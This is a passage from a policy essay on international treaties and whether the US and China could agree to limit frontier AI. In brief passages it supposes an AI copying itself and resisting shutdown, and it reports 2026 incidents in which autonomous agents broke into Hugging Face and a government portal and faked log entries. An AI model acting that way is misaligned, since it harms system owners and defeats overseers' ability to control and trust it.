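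*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports at the time of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The deal does not seem to have led anywhere. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were not holding any dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race that could also weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

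McDonnell had anticipated this difficulty in 2023, suggesting that a great power would refuse an agreement with one rival that weakened its position against another, even if the agreement preserved the balance with the first. American officials had much the same concern about New START, which still restrained Russia but also limited the American arsenal while China's grew.

The end of New START supports Rawls's worry that agreements based on interests last only while the balance of power suits them. Still, the treaty's limits survived for about three years without inspections, during a war in which the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. Each side presumably preferred the limits to an expensive arms race and could watch the other's missile bases by satellite. A treaty based on interests can survive much hostility, but it is vulnerable when a new power emerges that it does not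 cover.

### Features that went with success

The more successful treaties did not require the leading states to fall behind a rival. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear arsenals, and the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. New START ended when one party decided that it was falling behind a state outside the treaty.

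Cheating was also easier to detect under the treaties that worked better. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration, and scientists found the banned CFC in the air, whereas the Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a defector described it. However, detection helped only when other states could respond effectively, as they could to a factory making CFCs but not to a government determined to have a nuclear bomb.

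The ozone treaty gave its members benefits that outsiders could not get, and its parties could tighten its limits as substitutes improved. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology, which was a weaker incentive for a state that wanted weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention gave states little reason to join, or to stop cheating if they had joined.

These cases can't prove a general law, because they are famous treaties chosen to illustrate the argument. McDonnell also selected the three cases on which he based his conditions. The ozone treaty had almost every advantage, including cheap substitutes, a small number of producers and no military use, so we can't tell from its success which of these was essential. A better test would include the many negotiations that never produced a treaty, and would use records made before the outcome was known to establish what each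 government wanted.

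## Technology treaties that rested mainly on shared values

A cloned child born in one country does not threaten the security or trade of any other. A government that wants a worldwide ban on human cloning therefore probably wants it on moral grounds. This makes cloning a good test of whether shared values can produce a treaty with little help from interests. Governments and campaigners also appealed mainly to values when negotiating rules on blinding lasers, nuclear weapons and AI, though interests mattered more in those cases than in cloning.

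### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. Four years later France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning human beings. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a cloned baby. But they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells, hoping to grow tissue that a patient's body will not reject.

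The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country make its own rules about research cloning. Both sides could appeal to human dignity, because they disagreed about whether an early embryo has it. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question for two years. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to one year.

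A treaty against reproductive cloning alone would have given both sides something they wanted. But supporters of a total ban thought such a treaty would imply that it was acceptable to create embryos in order to destroy them. They also argued that once laboratories had cloned embryos, it would be hard to stop someone from implanting one. States that bargain over interests often accept part of what they want, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did when they first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs. Compromise is harder on a moral prohibition if one side thinks that a partial ban amounts to approving whatever it leaves out.

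According to UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*, governments turned to a declaration after failing to produce a binding treaty. The General Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members supported it. According to the United Nations press release on the vote, the declaration calls for a ban on all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that opposes therapeutic cloning can read "inasmuch as" to mean "because", while one that allows it can read "to the extent that" and conclude that its own research is permitted.

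Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reports that all the Islamic countries abstained when the UN legal committee approved the text in February. Opponents argued that a text so many countries had refused to support would carry little weight.

They seem to have been right. Britain voted against the declaration and was among the countries that said it would not affect their research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Two months later, scientists in Newcastle reported that they had cloned a human embryo. In 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. The United States had pushed for the worldwide ban, but Congress never passed a ban at home.

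Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, but the declaration probably had little to do with this. Many countries ban reproductive cloning in their own law, and the procedure would be extremely dangerous for mother and child. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned eggs.

A smaller group of states did make binding rules. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union, that promotes human rights and democracy. Its Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine opened for signature in 1997, and a 1998 protocol to it prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. About 30 states have joined the convention and about two dozen the protocol.

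The protocol left each country to define "human being", which avoided the dispute that later defeated the UN treaty. When the Netherlands signed, for example, it declared that the term meant someone who had been born. But only parties to the Oviedo Convention can join the protocol, and even among European democracies, two important countries have stayed out of the convention, a detailed text on human dignity, for opposite reasons. Britain considers it too strict, since Article 18 prohibits creating embryos for research, which Britain allows. Germany has stayed out largely because it considers some of the rules on medical research too lax.

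### Blinding laser weapons

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the 1980s engineers could also build portable lasers meant to destroy an enemy's eyesight from far away. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argued that such weapons were especially cruel because they would leave their victims incurably blind.

At first this argument persuaded few governments. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Sweden proposed a ban in 1973, more than twenty years before states agreed to one. The Red Cross held meetings of experts, and most of them favoured new rules, but a formal decision by governments still looked difficult. The ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* explains why. A few governments wanted the weapons, many others were indifferent to a problem that nobody had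 shown to be urgent, and governments were generally reluctant to add to the treaties on the laws of war.

The American position changed in 1995. The United States had been developing tactical lasers for more than two decades and had resisted restrictions on them. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes that year, and the Red Cross was campaigning for a ban on blinding lasers. In September the Defense Department announced that it would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It then cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that the army had been about to produce. States adopted the ban at a conference in Vienna in October, as a protocol to the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons.

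Negotiators narrowed the rule before adopting it. The Red Cross had suggested a one-sentence ban on blinding as a method of warfare. A January 1995 draft would have prohibited using laser beams against eyesight in a way that caused permanent blindness, which would have covered a soldier who deliberately pointed a rangefinder at someone's eyes. The final text prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It requires armies to take precautions with other lasers, but does not prohibit incidental blinding. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the protocol does not prohibit developing or stockpiling blinding lasers and provides for no inspections or sanctions.

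More than 100 states have joined the ban on blinding laser weapons, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. China was offering a portable blinding laser for sale in 1995 and reportedly stopped making it after the ban. No army is known to have used the banned lasers on a large scale.

The protocol succeeded in large part because blinding lasers have little military value. An army that can see an enemy soldier well enough to blind him can usually shoot him, and goggles can block a laser if its wavelength is known. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they needed most. Governments also had a selfish reason to agree, since cheap blinding weapons could have threatened their own soldiers and pilots.

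But low military value does not explain why states banned blinding lasers, since they usually let useless weapons disappear without a treaty. The American and Chinese programmes also show that some officials expected the lasers to be useful. The humanitarian campaign made governments embarrassed to defend a weapon that most of them had ignored. Humanitarian principle probably put the ban on the agenda, and the great powers probably accepted it because they lost little by it. The protocol is therefore weak evidence that the same principle could persuade them to give up a weapon they considered essential.

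### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

Supporters of a nuclear ban tried to apply that principle to the weapon the great powers value most. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear explosions do to people, with evidence from doctors, scientists and survivors. Participants asked whether any state could justify using nuclear weapons, given that no hospital system could cope with the victims, whereas earlier talks had mostly focused on the balance between rival powers. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of activist groups, pressed governments to ban the weapons.

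On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the vote against. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, the treaty took effect in January 2021 and prohibits developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its preamble calls any use of them "abhorrent to the principles of humanity".

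By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended that month. The parties called on those states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI in nuclear command systems. No NATO member has joined either, nor have Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection.

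The treaty has changed little about who has nuclear weapons. Its parties had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them, and many also belonged to regional nuclear-free zones. The ban therefore requires little change from the states that joined, although it would require drastic change from those that refused. In 2026 the parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests with governments and organisations willing to help, but they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

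Supporters reply that membership is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because they expect it to stigmatise nuclear weapons even in countries that have not joined. If people come to see the bomb as they now see poison gas, banks may refuse to lend to its makers, voters may object to paying for it, and allies may stop hosting it. Governments would then find the weapons more trouble than they are worth. The 1997 landmine treaty offers some support for this view, since the United States never joined but for many years hardly used or exported mines. There is also some evidence from finance, where the Dutch pension fund ABP decided in 2018 to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons.

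Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, claimed that the 2026 conference had affected nuclear powers despite their absence. She cited Britain's new inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expansion of its compensation law for test victims. Even if the conference prompted both decisions, they concern victims of past explosions, not the weapons the two countries still have. The evidence would be stronger if a state cancelled a new missile or sent home an ally's bombs and gave stigma as a reason. The conference's own declaration expresses alarm that nuclear states are modernising their arsenals.

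A more troubling objection is that stigma affects some governments much more than others. Both of Parke's examples come from democracies, where veterans and voters can embarrass ministers. A campaign has much less influence on North Korea. If stigma led Britain and France to disarm while their rivals did not, other governments might conclude that yielding to moral pressure had made the two countries less safe. Supporters can answer that no movement starts in every country at once, but this would not reassure a country whose neighbour had kept its nuclear weapons.

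Recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty also weaken the stigma argument. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Their governments had accepted a humanitarian rule for years and still recognised that mines harm civilians, but they decided that defence mattered more. A shared value can outlast a change in the balance of power, as Rawls's account would suggest, but a government may still stop acting on it.

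### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 but is not yet in force, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. It relies openly on the values of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its preamble refers to extending cooperation to states that "share the same values" and aims to preserve those values as AI develops (Council of Europe, 2024).

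The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel but not China. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the organisation invited interested states that shared its values and aims.

The convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect existing rights. According to its explanatory report, the convention is not intended to create new ones. For instance, if a city used an AI system to decide who received welfare payments, the government would have to guard against discrimination and let people challenge the decision. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, and their authorities may respond by banning or suspending certain uses.

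Private companies build most advanced AI systems, but the convention's requirements are looser for them than for governments. Each party must apply the convention's rules to its public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a party may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks, and it must declare which it chose. According to the explanatory report, these measures can include voluntary ones and need not involve new laws. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Norway chose to apply the rules directly and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will apply the rules to companies through its AI Act.

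The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had always wanted a treaty that covered private actors. The compromise covers them, but two parties could ratify it and impose very different duties on the same company. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that this lack of clarity makes the law less predictable and could endanger the convention's overall aim. In the compromise's defence, a stricter rule might have kept out countries that regulate companies lightly, such as the United States. If so, the signatories shared a belief in human rights but did not agree on who should have to respect them.

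The convention excludes national defence, using a phrase from the Council of Europe's statute. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

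The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 twenty states and the European Union had signed it, but only the Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification did not count toward the three required from members. The United States and Britain had signed on the first day but not ratified.

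Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting human rights without immediately having to change its laws, although it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Portfolio suggests that some governments hesitate to ratify because the conference of parties could gradually develop common expectations that limit their choices, while their competitors accept no such limits. The European Union found it easier to go first because it had already passed the AI Act.

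The convention could in principle apply to a catastrophe, since an AI system that might help kill millions of people threatens the right to life. Parties must match their measures to how severe and likely the harm is. The preamble encourages them to consider wider risks to human health and the environment, and leaves room for further agreements on specific issues.

Most of the likely ways AI could cause a catastrophe fall into one of the convention's gaps. Suppose a company trains a model that can design a deadly virus. While the model is in development, the convention does not apply unless the company tests it in a way that could interfere with human rights. A government could argue that the training was dangerous enough to count, but the text mentions only "testing or similar activities". Once the company releases the model, a party may rely on voluntary measures to control it. If an army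 builds the same model, the convention does not apply, and an intelligence agency could claim the national security exemption. The convention also sets no limit on how capable a system may become. It was written mainly to protect people from unfair or oppressive uses of AI, and would be a poor basis for preventing a global disaster unless the parties added a much more specific agreement.

### Depth of values and breadth of membership

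Every treaty based on values may face a trade-off between demanding rules and wide membership, because few states will share enough values to accept such rules together. The Oviedo Convention and Article 5 of the AI convention both fit this pattern. Article 5 requires parties to protect the separation of powers and the independence of judges. A government that rejects these principles at home could not honestly accept the article, however much it feared AI. Removing it would make the convention easier for China to join but would also remove much of what its supporters wanted.

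All five permanent members of the Security Council accepted the ban on blinding lasers, though they disagree deeply about human rights and democracy. They needed to agree only that armies should not set out to blind people, which does not require a common theory of dignity. A value can be widely shared if it is narrow enough. This supports the constitutionalist claim that common values exist, but a narrow value can justify fewer further rules.

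The states that stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons don't openly reject the value behind it. The five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty say they eventually want a world without nuclear weapons, but they give more weight to their own security in the meantime. Persuading them that nuclear war would be a humanitarian disaster would change little, since they already believe it.

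The members of the Council of Europe share a human rights court whose judgments bind them, which few other groups of states do. Yet the treaty they wrote was general and had large exemptions, and two years later none of them had ratified it. Deeply shared values evidently do not guarantee that states will accept demanding obligations.

The concessions required of states with the technology explain these three cases better than the number of values those states share. The great powers lost little by banning blinding lasers but would have lost a great deal by giving up nuclear weapons. Cloning is different because the states that wanted a total ban would have given up no research by accepting a treaty against reproductive cloning alone, and they refused it on principle. A proposal based on values can therefore fail even when nearly every government agrees with a weaker version, because its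 strongest supporters will not accept that version.

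## Whether states share an interest in limiting frontier AI

A treaty to limit frontier AI would require the most from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Whether it would serve both depends on which danger they want to prevent. A government might give up very little by keeping AI away from terrorists, but a rule to stop any country from dominating the others could take away that government's main reason for building AI.

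According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), four worries recur in national policies: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. Governments that share these worries can still disagree about what they would give up to avoid the dangers.

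### Attacks by terrorists and criminals

A terrorist group that used an AI model to design a virus could start an outbreak that reached both the United States and China. Neither government would gain from this, so both would benefit if every developer tested its models for this ability and kept dangerous ones away from unknown users. Such a rule would also leave the balance between the two powers roughly as it was, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons while they stopped others from getting them. GCSP reports that in May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

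Such a rule would mainly burden companies that let anyone download their models, because they cannot take back a model once people have copied it. Chinese companies publish more of their best models this way than the leading American companies do, so China would probably give up more. The United States would have to share some of what it knows about testing, which might reveal what its own models can do.

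The United States and China have a weaker common interest in preventing cyberattacks than in preventing biological attacks. Both governments run their own hacking operations and would want to continue them, so a rule could cover only attacks by others, and a victim often can't tell whether a criminal gang works for a government. Hackers can also choose their targets, whereas a virus can spread back to the country it came from. Washington also regards China as part of the problem. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports that Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were reportedly using, was to keep American laboratories ahead.

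### Accidents between militaries

If missile-warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and recommended immediate retaliation, the American and Chinese governments would both want a person to have time to question it. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections. It also required little of either side, since neither had publicly said it wanted to leave that decision to a machine.

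Two years later, Trump and Xi apparently went further. UDN reports that, after their summit in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Both militaries would have to give up more if they took this seriously. An air-defence system that waits ten seconds for an officer's approval is useless against a missile that arrives in eight. Each side would want to accept such a delay only if the other did too, and neither could easily check. A software update could remove the delay, and an outsider can't see whether an officer made a decision or just pressed a button.

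A government might keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons even if it suspected its rival of cheating, because it fears its own machine's mistakes. If enough of its weapons would survive an attack, it can wait for a human decision. It has less reason to wait for one before using a swarm of drones, because the enemy might destroy the swarm in the first minute.

The Chinese and US militaries already have ways to talk about accidents. They discussed crisis communication in Washington in early November 2026 and maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). The Shanghai talks concerned ships and aircraft in general, but officers could use the same contacts to explain why an autonomous drone had strayed.

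### Loss of control

An AI system might copy itself onto outside computers and resist being shut down. If it were capable enough, the damage would spread beyond the country that built it, so both powers would gain from preventing this. The usual proposal is to limit or supervise training that uses more than a certain amount of computing power (compute). Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

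A compute limit would affect the United States and China differently. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies can also buy better chips, because their government restricts exports to China. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States could train a model with 10^28 FLOP and China one with 10^27. A limit of 10^26 would cut the compute available for an American model by a factor of 100 and for a Chinese model by a factor of 10, leaving the two countries level. China could no longer overtake the United States by building larger models, but the United States would lose the advantage its chips now give it.

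Whether the sacrifice seems worthwhile to a government depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is, and in the race calculation above, one optimistic government was enough to make the bargain fail. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said it must develop under human control. A strict compute limit therefore fails the usefulness test in Washington at present. We know less about Beijing, because Xi's remark does not commit China to a limit and it is easy to favour restraint while the other side refuses it.

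Both governments could still accept a much weaker rule, such as a promise to tell each other when a dangerous system escaped. Each would risk some embarrassment and perhaps revealing a few secrets, but it could go on building AI.

### One state's decisive advantage

A government may want AI because it could bring a lasting military or economic lead. Suppose each government values dominating its rival at 100, being dominated at −100, and a treaty that prevents both at 0. A government that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning expects to gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 by racing, so it would refuse the treaty. A rival that agreed about the odds would expect to lose 60 by racing, so it would be eager to sign.

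Both could also refuse. If each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect to gain 40, although they couldn't both be right. Something like this may be happening now. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

These governments would have a common interest if they feared defeat much more than they wanted victory. If being dominated had a value of −400 instead of −100, both governments, each still optimistic enough to put its chance of winning at 70%, would expect to lose 0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 100 = 50 by racing, and both would prefer the treaty. Nobody outside the two governments knows which figures are more accurate. Trump has said he wants to preserve American leadership, which suggests that he thinks more about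 winning, though a leader who was afraid of losing might say the same.

### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September 2026 to discuss trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this their first dialogue on AI and described it as part of the existing trade talks. Arab48 reported that, before the summit that followed, Bessent said the two sides had discussed cyberattacks by non-state groups and uncontrolled AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

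On 25 September the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and on further talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
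| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use its term "super intelligence", which the Chinese text avoids. The difference matters little for now, because this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty. Lawyers might read a duty concerning "super intelligence" to cover only systems more capable than people, whereas one concerning "AI" could cover a program that sorts mail.

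The announcement also left open who would run the channel and which incidents would qualify. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent entering a website in either country without authorization would be a likely reason to use the channel. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

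In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentator says the next US-China talks should settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly the two sides must report an incident, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would bring the channel much closer to a binding rule.

Bessent described more modest aims in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. According to the Chinese account, Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington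 had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. UDN reported that the two governments had scheduled their next exchange on AI for 27 November.

None of these announcements limits what either country may build. Two separate statements that use different names for the same talks show little sign that either country intended to create legal duties. The understanding on military decisions is also hard to treat as law, since Bessent described it in a television interview. The contacts are still useful, because governments are unlikely to agree on when to stop training a model if they have never agreed on what an incident is.

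American domestic policy is similar. According to GCSP, Trump ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order explicitly rejected compulsory licences. Arab48 reports that before the September summit Trump opposed new restrictions that might slow development, though he said the authorities could step in when necessary.

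Trump can consistently agree to talks while refusing to slow down. Chan suggested to The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve discussions. That confidence also gives him less reason to accept a limit. For now, both governments seem to see a shared interest in understanding each other's accidents, but at least one sees no shared interest in restraint.

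### Whether the 2026 incidents changed either government's position

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to cover their tracks with false log entries. The Australian authorities later reported that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government portal for health data. VOA cites both incidents as evidence of a danger the two powers share.

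A similar incident could be dangerous between rivals, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times. If AI agents from one country entered sensitive systems in the other, it is unclear how the first government could convince the second that it had not ordered an attack. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want a communication channel, whatever it thinks about the chance of human extinction.

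The incidents cannot have started the cooperation, because Bessent had already announced the protocol against rogue actors in May. They may have widened it, since the September talks also covered agents that nobody had told to attack. But the only evidence for this is the timing, and officials might have raised the subject anyway.

The incidents do not seem to have changed either government's position on limits. Trump continued to oppose new restrictions after the attack on Hugging Face. Xi's remark about human control fits what he and Biden had already said about nuclear weapons in 2024. The Chinese government could also attribute the incidents to one American company's systems and trust its own engineers more as a result.

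*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) warned that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, and recommended that governments set up ways to report it. This fits the American and Chinese response so far, which has produced a plan for reports but no restraint. Either government would give much stronger evidence of a changed position by delaying a valuable model for safety and asking the other to do the same.

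### Three proposals for a treaty

Scholefield and her co-authors propose a "conditional" treaty, under which development continues unless tests show that a particular model is too dangerous. Once a model's training compute passed a threshold, public AI safety institutes would examine it at intervals during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development of the model paused. The treaty would need both the United States and China to join, and would ideally cover military models too.

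This proposal relies on a fairly narrow interest in avoiding harm from models that fail a test. One advantage is that governments don't have to agree on how risky AI is before they sign. A government that thinks AI is safe should expect its models to pass and signing to require little of it, while a more worried government gets a way to stop the models it fears.

However, states do have to agree on who judges whether a system is safe. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may get the deepest access only to models built in its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its findings. Washington and Beijing would then each have to trust a body in the other's country that had approved a model built there. Joint teams of inspectors might help, but each government would worry about what the other's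 experts learned.

Finke considers a firm cap on training compute, which the parties would raise in stages as the danger fell. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, and that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Their common interest is in gaining time to make AI systems safer and help society cope with them. His argument depends heavily on the assumption about fear, which is reasonable for a study of how such a treaty should end but leaves out the main difficulty in getting Trump to sign one.

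The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies extreme risks from AI, has published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its parties would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, "by any means". They would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to prevent other states from doing so. The draft is based on states' shared interest in survival, because no state can accept even one violation if a single ASI built anywhere could kill everyone.

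| Proposal | Interest it relies on | How its limits change or end |
|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Avoiding harm from particular models | Development pauses if an institute finds an unacceptable risk, and the recommendations include no exit terms |
| Finke | Gaining time to prepare | The treaty runs for 5 years and the parties can extend it by 2, and a state can withdraw on 4 months' notice |
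| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Survival | Conditions include expert agreement that methods for controlling ASI work, and a cautious international project |

### Thresholds, inspections and reasons to join

Proposals and policies differ by up to a factor of a million on how much computation should trigger supervision. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. GCSP reports that a range of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 is emerging from national policies. A low threshold makes it harder to hide dangerous work just below it, but it would cover far more ordinary research and so give more states a reason to refuse.

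Inspectors could verify a limit by tracking the chips. Scholefield and colleagues propose that manufacturers report their sales and that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, report how much each customer uses. Satellites and infrared cameras could find large data centres, and inspectors could visit them at short notice. Chips might eventually transmit their own location and activity, but this needs more research, and states would still have to deal with the chips already in use.

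States without frontier models would mostly join for trade and technology. Scholefield and her co-authors discuss a plan by the scholar Robert Trager and his colleagues to certify states that follow common standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with states that don't. This resembles the trade rules that helped the ozone treaty grow, and it would work best if both the United States and China took part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would use a harsher incentive by letting only parties own or operate chips that might lead to ASI without supervision.

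These incentives would do little for the two leading states. China might value better access to chips, which the United States could offer in return for inspections. But the United States restricts those chips because it fears what China would do with them, so offering them would require some of the trust that inspections are supposed to create.

### Exit terms

Finke surveyed nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that they mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave. None specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. A treaty on AI needs such conditions, because governments expect large benefits from the technology and will want to know when they can have them.

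He recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could also leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because the fastest-built large data centre took about that long to complete. If a country outside the treaty suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, the parties would have time to respond before it finished building a data centre to house them.

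The same calculation could work against the treaty. A party that planned to leave could build data centres while still a member, give notice and begin training four months later. The cap limits the compute used to train a model, so large data centres would not by themselves break it. A longer notice period would give the others more warning, but it would leave everyone more exposed to a country that never joined. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

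Finke acknowledges another problem with fixed terms. If companies expect the treaty to lapse, they will prepare for that, and the race could then restart with more chips and better methods. A state that wanted this outcome would only have to reject every proposed condition until the term ran out.

Conditions based on safety avoid this but are hard to write. Finke describes a test in which a company paid people to make its system produce harmful answers. After 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. The company then opened a version of the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

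The conditional treaty has the opposite weakness, because Scholefield and colleagues include no exit terms in their recommendations. If the final text had none either, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would normally prevent a state from withdrawing. Governments that are unsure how AI will develop may refuse to sign a treaty they can't leave.

### Objections to a common interest in limits

Experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, so a sceptic can say that governments have no agreed danger to negotiate about. This is a good objection to a compute cap, which restricts development immediately, but a weaker one to a conditional treaty, under which an optimist gives up little unless the tests go badly. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks they expect and which safeguards would reduce them. He expects many contradictory answers, but even a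 short list of shared fears would help negotiators decide what to test.

A second difficulty, the problem of relative gains, is that a government may reject a rule that makes both countries safer if the other country gains more from it. Drafters can reduce this problem by choosing rules that leave the gap between the two unchanged. If the United States is seven months ahead of the other country and both must spend three months testing each model, it stays seven months ahead. A compute cap does not preserve the gap. But a third country that stayed outside the testing agreement would gain three months on both, so even a rule that was neutral between the two powers would eventually need more members.

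Secret development is less of a problem while frontier models need huge data centres, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. If the amount required halved every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP today would need only about 3 × 10^24 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, and a fixed cap on compute would prevent less and less. The parties could lower the cap regularly, as several proposals recommend, but they might disagree over each revision.

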